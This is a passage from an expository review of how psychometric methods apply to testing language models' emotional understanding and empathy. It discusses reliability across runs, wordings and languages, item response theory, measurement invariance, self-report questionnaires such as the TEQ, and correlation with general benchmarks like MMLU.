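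*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared 6,245 Korean adults' answers to a questionnaire about digital skills with the answers a model gave while playing 1,300 people of matching age, sex, education and region. The simulated answers were internally consistent, with an alpha of about .94. But the model chose the lowest rating in at most 0.3% of its answers, while real people chose it in 14 to 22%. Among people aged 60 and over with no more than primary education, 86% gave the lowest rating to every question about computers, and none of the simulated respondents did. A developer relying on the simulation would have added harder questions and missed the need for easier ones. An emotion test developed this way could have a similar gap, because it has to work for people who find emotions hard to understand, and a model that scores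 well above the human average may not make their mistakes.

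## How stable are the scores across runs, wordings and languages?

A language model that scores .80 on the STEU may score differently if a researcher repeats the test, rewords the prompt, reorders the options, replaces the questions or translates them. Repeating the test without changing anything else measures only the first of these five sources of error.

| What changes | Example with the Alfonso item |
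|---|---|
| The run | The researcher sends exactly the same prompt again |
| The wording | "Alfonso is most likely to feel" becomes "What does Alfonso probably feel?" |
| The order of the options | Relief comes first instead of fourth |
| The items | A different story about relief replaces this one |
| The language | The model reads the item in Chinese |

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, estimates how much each source contributes to variation in scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to models that rate how appropriate language learners' replies are. Researchers run every combination of prompt and model several times, then divide the variance in scores among the sources. The theory also distinguishes changes that affect all models equally from those that affect some more than others, which is important for emotion tests. If a new wording lowers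 every model's score by three points, their ranking stays the same, but every comparison with a human average is off by three points. If it lowers only one model's score by ten points, the ranking can change too.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyses benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' replies. If a judge tends to favour certain models, adding questions won't reduce the resulting error, and only adding judges will help.

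### Repeated runs

A small spread over repeated runs doesn't show that a model is good at the test. A program that always picked the first option would get the same score every time. In Williams and Rosman's study, TinyLlama, the weakest kind of model tested, scored .24 on the STEU with a standard deviation of .00, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored .71 with a standard deviation of .05.

A small spread in scores also doesn't show that the items measure one thing. If a model always answered the questions about relief correctly and those about regret incorrectly, its total would never change, even if the two sets measured different abilities.

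Cronbach's alpha relies on differences between respondents, so when the "respondents" are runs of one model, it depends on how the model's answers vary from run to run. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models rated a fictional person on four qualities, such as fairness and intelligence. Alpha was .92 for 199 people and .88 for 210 responses from GPT-4o, which means that when GPT-4o gave one harsh rating, it tended to give others in the same response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no computable alpha because it gave the lowest possible rating on all four questions in 99.5% of its responses.

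Researchers can also compute alpha over a set of different models, as *Value Portrait* (2025) does for a test of values. It reports alphas from .76 to .96 and concludes that the items for each value measure the same construct. But alpha depends on how much the chosen models differ. Williams and Rosman's eleven models ranged from .15 to .80 on the STEU, with a standard deviation of .21. Alpha is about .88 by a simple version of the formula, which tends to give a low estimate because it treats all 42 questions as equally hard. For the three best models alone, the standard deviation is .04 and the same formula gives a negative number, so their totals provide no evidence that the questions distinguish between them.

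Cronbach's alpha will be high on almost any test if the models range from tiny to leading ones, because the leading models do better at nearly everything. Even a test that mixed emotion questions with arithmetic would probably look internally consistent.

### How much can 42 questions show?

The STEU's 42 situations are a small sample of all the situations its author could have written. If a model gets 80% of them right, and we treat them as a random sample, the standard error is

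$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{42}} = 0.062$$

The 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, or plus or minus 12 points. GPT-4o, which scored .80 in Williams and Rosman's study, could therefore plausibly have scored anywhere from .68 to .92 on another 42 questions of the same kind. That range excludes one of the two student averages, .60, but includes the other, .71. (People's averages would also change with new questions, so this is only a rough comparison.)

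The interval may even be too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends larger standard errors when questions come in related groups, and the STEU tests the same emotions in abstract, private and work settings. A model that understands relief in one setting will often understand it in the others. If a model always got all three questions about an emotion right or all three wrong, the test would contain only 14 independent pieces of information, and the standard error would rise to 11 points. But the test's author deliberately spread the questions over fourteen emotions, which makes the total score somewhat more dependable than if the questions had been drawn at random.

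Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, since a hard question is usually hard for both, but typical gaps are small. GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 7 points, or about three questions. Suppose those three were the only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, there would be a 25% chance that all three favoured the same model, the same as the chance of three coins all landing the same way up. Even when every disagreement favours the same model, its lead needs to be six questions, or 14 points, before that chance falls below 5%. If some disagreements go the other way, the lead needs to be larger.

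By this standard, most of the rankings among leading models on the STEU mean little. On Fang and colleagues' shortened test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% and the next three models each scored 85%, a difference of two questions. But the differences between the leading and the smallest models, such as the 56 points between GPT-4o and TinyLlama, are far too large to be due to the choice of questions.

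Running the test more often helps only a little with a single model's score. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) separates the two kinds of error:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *k* is the number of runs, μ is the model's average chance of a correct answer and σ² is the variance of that chance across questions. Only the first term shrinks with more runs. A model that always answers 29 of the 42 questions correctly, always misses four and gets the other nine right half the time again averages about 80%. Its standard error is 6.2 points with one run, 5.2 with ten and 5.1 with a thousand.

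Repeated runs are more useful for comparing models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) analyses many pairs of models on benchmarks such as mathematics problems. When both models answered the same questions, the noise from random answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs can then make a real difference between models easier to detect. The benefit for emotion tests depends on how often a model changes its answers. Most models in Williams and Rosman's results had standard deviations of .01 or .02, which suggests that there is less to gain.

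### When the test is a conversation

Scores can be much less stable when a model holds a conversation instead of choosing between options. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) presents a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots. An auditor model plays someone seeking help, and a judge model then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 19 measures, such as whether the chatbot recognises a crisis. In June 2026, Chacón Sartori ran the benchmark on three models in Mexican Spanish, then repeated it five times with the same scenarios and characters.

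| Model | Typical standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.75 |

These are medians over the 19 measures, and scores on some individual measures varied very widely. Claude Opus 4.7 was the steadiest model overall, but its score for providing suitable crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. A user in the same situation might get a nearly complete referral one time and almost nothing the next.

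The retest also changed where each model appeared weak. GPT-5.5 had scored only 6 for detecting crises in the original single conversation, but it averaged 9.4 over the five repeats. It again scored low on a measure that separates empathy from manipulation, averaging 5.2.

DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a different conversation every time, even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. Chacón Sartori explains that the setting has no effect in this model's reasoning mode. In one scenario, an older man mentions that his father beat him as a child and then changes the subject. Over ten runs, half of them at temperature 0, the model's score for not bringing the abuse up again ranged from 3 to 9.

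Some of this variation may come from the auditor, which improvises, so the simulated user may have said different things in each run. The range is still relevant to safety because real users vary too, but measuring a chatbot's own inconsistency would require replaying the same user messages. The ranking also changed with the scoring scheme, as Claude Opus 4.7 moved from second place to first when the judge scored the same conversations more strictly.

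### Wording and context

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's score on tests of reasoning about mental states. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes GPT-4's results on a faux pas test, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4 failed when asked whether the speaker knew, but succeeded when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. Apparently, it could work out the answer but wouldn't commit to it without near-certainty. A researcher who used only the first question would have concluded that GPT-4 couldn't do the task.

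Other changes look trivial but alter the meaning. Lin also cites a false-belief task on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. People can usually see what is on top of a box, so this change affects what a character knows and should affect the answer. GPT-4's failure suggests that it was relying on the familiar form of the story. Researchers therefore need to test rewordings that should change the answer as well as ones that should not.

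*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks how stable scores are on tests of sexism, racism and morality by rephrasing the questions and reversing the order of the answer options. The main emotion studies provide much less information about the effects of such changes. Schlegel and colleagues used the original instructions in all ten runs, so the spread of their scores reflects only the randomness of the answers. Williams and Rosman reordered their tests to keep models from exploiting the position of an answer, but they don't report how much the order affected the scores.

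Before giving models the STEU, Fang and colleagues added a profile of the user to the chatbot's memory. Some profiles described advantaged people, with money and useful connections, and others described disadvantaged people. The user has nothing to do with the characters in the stories, so the answers should have stayed the same.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
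| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Fang and colleagues report statistically significant score changes in 11 of 15 models. Some are negligible, such as the change of less than half a point in the small Phi-4-mini model. That is about a sixth of one question, and it can be significant only because the researchers repeated the test with many profiles. But Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points or more, which exceeds the gap between the average model and the average student in Schlegel and colleagues' study. The researchers read the reasoning of models that wrote it out and found that most had given the profile too much weight. This is a practical problem for chatbots with memory, and it means that a score from an empty chat window may not describe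 the same model in everyday use.

### Difficulty and discrimination

A total score treats all questions alike. Item response theory instead models the chance that a particular respondent answers a particular question correctly. In the version with two parameters per question, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use for general AI benchmarks, the chance is

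$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the respondent's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. Average ability is usually set at 0. The table shows three made-up questions.

| Question | *a* | *b* | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
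| C | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |

Difficulty is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance, so it is 0 for A and C and 1 for B. Discrimination is how steeply the chance rises around that point. Going from an ability of −1 to 1 raises the chance by 76 percentage points on A but only by 24 on C, so a correct answer to C says much less about who is better. (On a multiple-choice test, even the weakest respondents get some questions right by guessing, and a three-parameter version allows for this.)

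These parameters can help find bad questions. Hofmann and colleagues estimated them from the results of 102 language models and found that many of the questions with low discrimination had the wrong answer in the key. On an emotion test, where the key is often open to dispute, the same method could identify questions that should be rechecked.

The formula also shows why a test stops being informative once models do very well on it. A question provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) of information about ability, which is greatest when the chance of success is 50%. Question A provides only about a fourteenth as much information about a respondent with an ability of 2 as about one with an ability of 0. Most of the STEU's questions may now provide little information about leading models.

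Estimating the parameters dependably takes far more respondents than the six to fifteen models in the main studies that used the STEU.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that the questions work in the same way for people and models, or for any other groups. *Position* (2025) gives a formal definition by the psychometrician William Meredith, which in the notation used here is

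$$F(X \mid \theta, g) = F(X \mid \theta)$$

*X* is the score, θ is the ability and *g* is the group. The equation means that once we know a test-taker's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score. Suppose that question A has a difficulty of 0 for people but −1 for models, perhaps because the models' training text contains many similar stories. A model would then have an 88% chance of getting it right and a person a 50% chance, even if both had the same ability of 0. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

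Metric invariance, one of the weaker forms of invariance, requires each question to be equally strongly related to the ability in both groups, but allows its difficulty to differ between them. That is enough for comparing correlations. Lin explains that comparing people's and models' average scores requires a stricter form, in which the difficulties match too.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same general-knowledge questions in seven. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination separately for each language. Difficulty correlated about .50 between languages on average. Discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, correlated only about .10, so a question that separated them in English might not do so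 in Japanese.

Noisy estimates explain only a small part of the low correlation between languages. Dhar and colleagues split the models into two random halves and used each half to estimate the discrimination of the mathematics problems in one language. The two sets of estimates correlated .61, which implies a reliability of about .76 for the full set of models by the Spearman-Brown formula. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation between languages from .10 to .13.

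The researchers also checked whether the difficulty of individual questions changed relative to English, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. It changed significantly for 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the general-knowledge questions they tested. These figures exclude the most stable quarter of the questions, which served as the baseline, so the share of all mathematics problems is closer to 36%. Model rankings were more stable. When the researchers selected questions by their difficulty in one language, models' results on those questions closely matched their ranking on the full test in another language, with typical correlations of .95 for mathematics and .88 for general knowledge.

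Applying these results to emotion tests is an inference, because none of the questions were about emotions and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The difficulty of emotion questions may be less consistent across languages, though this would need testing. Difficulty was less consistent for subjects such as the humanities and business than for science and medicine, and words for emotions often lack exact equivalents in other languages.

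Differences in scores between languages are also hard to interpret. On the objective tasks in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, most models do better in English than in Chinese. They may understand emotions less well in Chinese, or the Chinese questions may be harder or have a less suitable answer key. *Lost in Translation* (2026) has the same problem with questions about social bias. Translating a question tended to change different models' scores in similar ways. But all the models read the same translation, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the models had different associations in each language or the translation had changed the question.

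Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and similar subjects, five times each in Chinese and English. A model's answers were very similar from run to run in the same language, but changing the language raised some of its scores and lowered others.

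No published study seems to have formally tested measurement invariance between people and models, or between languages, on emotion questions given to models. Fang and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it compares average scores with and without a profile. A drop in the average could mean that the profile made the model worse at the whole task or changed how particular questions worked.

The difficulty of Schlegel and colleagues' questions for people correlated only .46 with their difficulty for models, which also hints that the questions may work differently for the two groups. If they worked the same way and the estimates were precise, the correlation within each test should be close to 1. The estimates are rough because only six models were tested, so the result doesn't disprove invariance, but it gives little reason to assume it.

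### Which checks should researchers run?

Under Lin's workflow, first posted in 2025, the amount of evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. Those who use a model to draft test questions only have to show that the questions work, while those who describe a model's psychological characteristics have to run a full set of checks on the test itself.

| Check | What researchers do |
|---|---|
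| Test-retest reliability | Repeat the whole test in separate sessions, for example 5 to 100 times |
| Parallel forms | Reword the questions and change the order, labels and punctuation of the options |
| Parameter and version stability | Vary settings such as temperature, and test again after updates |
| Internal consistency | Check whether answers to different questions go together |
| Internal structure | Use factor analysis to see whether the questions form the expected groups |
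| Response process | Change relevant and irrelevant details and see whether the answers change accordingly |
| Relations with other tests | Compare scores with tests of the same attribute and of different ones |
| Measurement invariance | Test it before comparing the averages of people and models |

Lin warns that researchers still need repeated runs at temperature 0, because small rounding differences in the computation can change an answer and companies sometimes update a model without saying so. Lin therefore recommends using a programming interface, where researchers can choose the exact version, instead of the chat window that Schlegel and colleagues used. For internal consistency, Lin prefers McDonald's omega to alpha because it doesn't assume that all questions measure the attribute equally well. Lin also treats very high consistency as a possible warning sign that a model is just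 matching its earlier answers.

Lin advises against using established human questions word for word, to reduce the risk that a model remembers the answers. But the STEU's human averages apply only to the original questions, so anyone who rewrites them has to test people again to get new averages.

The study would need little computing, at least for small models. Giving the STEU to 100 models in five wordings, with five runs of each, would produce 105,000 answers. Dhar and colleagues collected 568,900 in about 280 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. Finding 100 sufficiently different models would be harder, because many small models are modified versions of the same few originals. The study would also need several hundred people to answer the same questions.

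## Can a model meaningfully fill in an empathy questionnaire?

A self-report questionnaire has no answer key, so its score depends on how well respondents know themselves. When someone agrees with the statement "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me", psychologists assume that the person has a fairly stable tendency to feel this way and is aware enough of it to report it.

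Neither assumption is safe for a language model. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) points out that a model will produce answers anyway, and researchers can average them into a score for a trait such as psychopathy even if the model has nothing like it. Shao and colleagues trace such answers to patterns in the training text, later training as an assistant, safety rules and the prompt. A model may therefore deny having feelings because its developers trained it to, without having observed anything about itself.

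### The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire

The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (TEQ), which Nathan Spreng and colleagues published in 2009, has 16 statements, mostly about affective empathy. Respondents rate how often each statement is true of them, from "never" (0 points) to "always" (4), so the maximum score is 64. Williams and Rosman gave the TEQ to the eleven models that took their performance tests and asked them to answer as if assessing their own emotional experiences.

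| Respondent | TEQ score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 9 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 |
| Falcon-7B | 1 |
| Copilot, Mistral-7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-2, TinyLlama | 0 |
| 200 psychology students | about 44.5 |

Williams and Rosman conclude that models fall well short of people in affective empathy because they "lack genuine emotional experiences".

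The zeros are hard to reconcile with the published scoring key. Eight of the 16 statements describe a lack of empathy, such as remaining unaffected when someone close is happy. The key reverses the scores for these, so "never" earns 4 points and "always" earns none. The table shows what different sets of answers would score with and without the reversal.

| Answers | Published key | Plain sum of ratings |
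|---|---|---|
| "Never" to everything | 32 | 0 |
| "Always" to everything | 32 | 64 |
| Random choices | about 32 | about 32 |
| As empathetic as possible | 64 | 32 |
| As unempathetic as possible | 0 | 32 |
| No answers, each counted as 0 points | 0 | 0 |

Under the published key, a model that answers every question can only score 0 by choosing "never" for all eight empathetic statements and "always" for all eight unempathetic ones. To do this deliberately, it would have to tell the two sets apart without a mistake. TinyLlama did no better than chance on the STEU, so it is very unlikely to have managed this. If it had chosen at random, it would have scored about 32 and rarely less than 20.

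Two other explanations are more plausible. The models may have replied that they have no feelings, and the researchers may have scored each such reply as 0. Or the researchers may have added up the ratings without reverse-scoring any items. Williams and Rosman describe the TEQ score as the sum of the responses across all items and leave the detailed scoring rules to a supplement. Their main text mentions neither reverse scoring nor refusals.

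If the unempathetic items weren't reverse-scored, GPT-4o's score can't be compared with the students'. If all 14 of its points came from empathetic statements and it answered "never" to all the unempathetic ones, the published key would give it 14 + 32 = 46, slightly more than the average student. If all 14 points came from the unempathetic statements, the key would give it 18. The total alone isn't enough to determine where in that range GPT-4o belongs.

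Even a correctly scored 14 would be weak evidence about whether GPT-4o shares other people's feelings. A model can write "always" next to every empathetic statement without feeling anything, so a score of 64 would not be good evidence of affective empathy, and a low score is therefore not good evidence of its absence. Models may well have no feelings, but showing that would take evidence other than the TEQ. Williams and Rosman note that researchers dispute whether self-reports measure affective empathy even in people.

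The contrast between the models' high cognitive and low affective empathy also comes from two different methods. The models solved problems in the cognitive tests but rated themselves in the affective one, and in people, scores from these two methods barely correlate. *Assessing Empathy Capability in Large Language Models* tests both kinds of empathy with conversational scenarios and reports that models outperform people and are balanced between the two kinds.

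### Do models' answers divide in the same way as people's?

Another study used questionnaires for both kinds of empathy. Yu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive and Affective Empathy as Humans?*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the Basic Empathy Scale and the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI). The IRI has 28 statements in four groups of seven, which *Empathy, Emotion Recognition, and Paranoia in the General Population* divides as follows:

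| Group | Kind of empathy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Cognitive | Looking at everyone's side before deciding |
| Fantasy | Cognitive | Getting involved with the feelings of characters in a novel |
| Empathic concern | Affective | Having tender feelings for less fortunate people |
| Personal distress | Affective | Feeling helpless in a very emotional situation |

Researchers check such groupings with factor analysis, which looks for sets of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. The IRI's groups are open to question even when people fill it in. *What Do You Have in Mind?* cites studies in which researchers doubt whether the fantasy and personal distress items measure empathy at all.

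GPT-4's answers showed the same dimensions of empathy as people's, while Llama 3's did not. GPT-4 also scored significantly lower than people on both cognitive and affective empathy. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) combines this study with Williams and Rosman's as tentative evidence that models have stronger cognitive than affective empathy. Yu and colleagues' result doesn't support this well, because GPT-4 scored below people on both. It also conflicts with performance tests, on which GPT-4 understood emotions better than most people. As with people, a model's description of its own cognitive empathy seems to be a poor guide to its skill.

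The matching dimensions are not very impressive. A factor analysis needs many respondents, and Yu and colleagues discuss how to prompt a model to simulate a diverse group of participants. When one model plays all the respondents, the factors describe how its characters differ. GPT-4 could reproduce the human pattern just by knowing that people who see both sides of an argument don't always get upset at a funeral. Llama 3's poorer match may only mean that it was worse at simulating a varied group.

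In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people whose personality profiles they knew. GPT-4's scores closely matched those people's own, but its answers were more consistent than the people's and formed more distinct factors. A likely reason is that GPT-4 worked from a general idea of, say, an agreeable person, whereas real agreeable people have exceptions, such as a brother they dislike.

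Factor analyses of models' answers to personality tests have had mixed results. Jung and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, cite two studies in which the factors were arbitrary and did not match those found in people. They also cite a third that added character descriptions to the prompts and found high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models.

### Models can tell what an item measures

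A model may also answer consistently because the wording of the questions reveals what they measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave open models standard questionnaires about personality and values. One of the personality items, "has a forgiving nature", obviously measures agreeableness.

The researchers showed seven models each item with the definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured that trait. The average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from .69 to .83 on the four questionnaires. It was only .09 on a set of realistic situations and replies that human raters' answers had linked to the same traits. One of these situations, about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, is related to agreeableness, though nothing in its wording indicates this.

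Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after the others run out of things to say. If a model answers consistently, the trait an item measures should explain much of the variation in the model's answers.

| Questionnaire | Variation explained, original items | Variation explained, rewritten items | Expected by chance |
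|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (44 items) | 49% | 24% | 9% |
| Values (40 items) | 53% | 43% | 23% |

The drop for personality was large and appeared in all eight models. The drop for values could be due to chance (p = .078). Some of the decline may be unrelated to recognition, because specific habits probably correlate less strongly than broad descriptions do, in people as well. On the other hand, the models still recognised many of the rewritten items, so the experiment removed only some of the clues.

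Instruction tuning, which teaches a text predictor to follow requests, seems to strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. The variation explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original value items but stayed at 45% on the rewritten ones.

The consistency did not extend to what the models were likely to write to users. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to various replies to real questions, then used these probabilities to rank the traits the replies expressed. These rankings correlated only .11 to .31 with the rankings from the questionnaires, whereas long and short questionnaires about the same traits correlated .74 to .77 with each other. The probability of a reply is a noisy measure of a trait because it depends heavily on the reply's length and phrasing. But adjusting for length did not remove the difference,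 and people's questionnaire answers did predict which of the same replies they identified with.

Most empathy items are as transparent as the items in Song and colleagues' questionnaires, none of which was about empathy. A model that recognises the topic can give the same stock response to every item, either claiming to care deeply or denying that it has feelings, and either response would look like a stable disposition.

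### Do self-ratings predict what models do?

Jung and colleagues compared 17 models' answers to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with how the same models behaved on ordinary tasks. They first checked reliability by counting how many answers stayed the same after a small change to the test.

Most models' answers were about as stable under rewording as those of 150 American participants. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least three-quarters of most models' answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. Only 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the racism scale stayed the same, and only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's on the sexism scale, which is about what random choices would produce.

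Scores on different questionnaires were related roughly as they are in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (r = .47). Jung and colleagues take this correlation and two others (.43 and −.37) as evidence of convergent validity. None of the three is statistically significant, because with 17 models a correlation has to reach about .49.

For the comparison with behaviour, the models did three tasks:

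- They wrote reference letters for men and women, which the researchers searched for stereotyped words.
- They recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving to a large American city.
- They gave advice on moral dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

The questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower bias scores tended to behave in a more biased way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit". Within a model family, larger models often had lower racism scores but steered Black users towards poorer areas more than smaller models did.

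Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Empathy questionnaires have the same weakness, since the model also rates its agreement with blunt statements on a subject that developers care about. A model could have learned what to say about its feelings separately from how to treat someone who is upset.

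The analogy is weaker in other respects. The acceptable answer to a sexist statement is obvious, so a biased model will tend to look better than it is. On an empathy item, a model would give one answer to sound caring and the opposite answer to be candid about having no feelings, so it is hard to predict whether its score will be too high or too low. The behavioural measures also used only one task for each subject, and only 16 models completed them. Researchers can check some empathy items against behaviour, such as whether a model considers both sides of a disagreement, but they can't observe whether it feels helpless.

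### A record of the character a model presents

A questionnaire can still be useful if researchers treat it as a record of how a model describes itself. What a chatbot claims to feel is part of the character it presents to users. Someone choosing a companion app for a lonely relative might want to know whether the chatbot will claim to share the relative's sadness, and a developer might want to know whether an update has changed this. A low TEQ score could be a good result for either purpose.

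Shao and colleagues make the best case for this use. The nine models they tested had such distinctive profiles that the researchers could identify each model from its answers. They interpret the profiles as patterns of response, not as human traits. The models also had some traits of response in common, such as high scores for helpfulness towards others and low scores for dominance, which the researchers attribute to training.

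They also recorded unanswered items separately, which matters for questions about feelings. The models gave no usable answer to 13% of the items overall, but the rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rate was 27% for items on emotional stability and under 4% for items on dominance and sadism. Counting unanswered items as zeros can badly distort a score. If a model skipped four of the TEQ's 16 items and earned 3 points on each of the others, it would score 36 instead of the 48 it would get by averaging 3 points on all 16.

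A questionnaire score describes a model under a particular prompt, because different instructions can lead the model to answer as a different character. The score is more informative for comparing models given the same instructions than for comparing models with students, who were reporting on their own lives.

The character a model plays in a questionnaire may also differ from the one users meet. Song and colleagues told models to adopt roles such as an elderly person or a right-wing person. On the longer values questionnaire, the models' answers shifted in much the same direction as real differences between groups in a European survey, with an average similarity of .60, where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the replies that the models were likely to write to users, the average similarity was −.03. A developer who wants to know what a chatbot will claim to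 feel when a user is grieving therefore also has to look at conversations with grieving users.

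## Is cognitive empathy in a model separate from general capability?

In 2023, GPT-4 did better than smaller models on emotion tests and on exam questions. If the same models always score highest on both, an emotion score may only repeat what a general benchmark already shows. This is a question of discriminant validity, which psychologists often check in people with a vocabulary test. For language models, the usual comparison is a general benchmark such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from many fields.

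### EQ-Bench and MMLU

In December 2023, Paech found a correlation of .97 between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores, so MMLU accounts for 94% of the variance in EQ-Bench scores. The other 6% includes random differences between runs, doubtful answers in the key, errors in MMLU itself and any ability specific to emotions. The estimate is imprecise because only 16 models had both scores. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about .91 to .99, which leaves between 2% and 16% of the variance unexplained.

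Llama 2 70B alone accounts for nearly 60% of the unexplained variance in EQ-Bench scores. It scored 51.6, about ten points more than its MMLU score predicts. Paech wondered whether role-play training might raise emotional intelligence, because the best open model on EQ-Bench was SynthIA, a role-play version of Llama 2 70B. But the only SynthIA version with a listed MMLU score did just two points better than predicted, which gives this idea little support.

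The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in general capability. The 16 models ranged from Oasst, which scored 27% on MMLU (guessing gives 25%), to GPT-4, which scored 86%. Among the nine models that scored above 60%, the correlation is .83, and MMLU leaves 32% of the variance unexplained. But noise makes up a larger share of the differences between similar models, so we can't attribute the whole 32% to differences in emotional understanding. Still, an emotion test is more likely to add information to a comparison of two similar models than to one of Oasst and GPT-4.

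Paech counted EQ-Bench's high correlation with a test of general knowledge in its favour. One aim was to find a quick stand-in for general ability, and EQ-Bench's 60 questions take far less time than the knowledge test's 14,000. EQ-Bench scores also correlated .94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' replies. The same results are a problem for anyone who wants to measure emotion understanding in particular. Two good emotion tests should correlate more with each other than with a knowledge test, but EQ-Bench correlated far less with SECEU, another emotion test (about .2), than with the knowledge test. SECEU's weaknesses may explain part of this, and only nine models had taken both tests, but the comparison provides no evidence of an emotional ability that both tests measure.

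### Why a high correlation might be expected

Understanding emotions in a text may depend on general ability. To answer EmoBench's question about Susan's mother, for example, a model has to keep track of who knows about the job offer. A model that can't do this will probably also do badly on many questions unrelated to feelings.

Emotional ability and general intelligence overlap in people too, but less than in models. MacCann's correlation of .73 between emotional abilities and crystallised intelligence leaves 47% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6% for EQ-Bench. Paech notes that studies in people disagree about whether emotional intelligence and IQ are positively related, negatively related or unrelated.

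Paech's explanation for the difference is that people's abilities depend on a complicated mix of genes and environment, while nearly all leading models share a similar architecture and learn from huge collections of text on every subject. Larger models with more training therefore tend to be better at everything. Similarly, taller schoolchildren know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, even though the two are separate traits.

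On this view, the correlation of .97 may reflect how companies build models more than how the abilities work. Emotion understanding could be a separate ability, but the separation is rarely visible in test scores because few developers have made a model that is much better at understanding emotions than at everything else.

### How factor analysis looks for separate abilities

Researchers use factor analysis to check whether several tests measure the same thing, because comparing two tests at a time can't show this. They take a whole table of correlations and work out how few underlying abilities, called factors, could have produced it. Here is a made-up table for four tests.

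| | Emotion test A | Emotion test B | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion test A | 1 | .80 | .50 | .50 |
| Emotion test B | .80 | 1 | .50 | .50 |
| Logic | .50 | .50 | 1 | .80 |
| Mathematics | .50 | .50 | .80 | 1 |

The method treats each score as a factor multiplied by a loading, plus a part that belongs to that test alone:

$$\text{score} = \text{loading} \times \text{factor} + \text{test-specific part}$$

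If two tests depend on the same factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. A single factor with loadings of about .77 would make all six correlations .60, which matches their average but is too low for the two pairs of similar tests and too high for the other four pairs. Two factors fit exactly, with the emotion tests loading .89 on one, the logic and mathematics tests loading .89 on the other, and a correlation of .63 between the factors. These numbers would be evidence for an emotional ability that is related to reasoning but separate from it.

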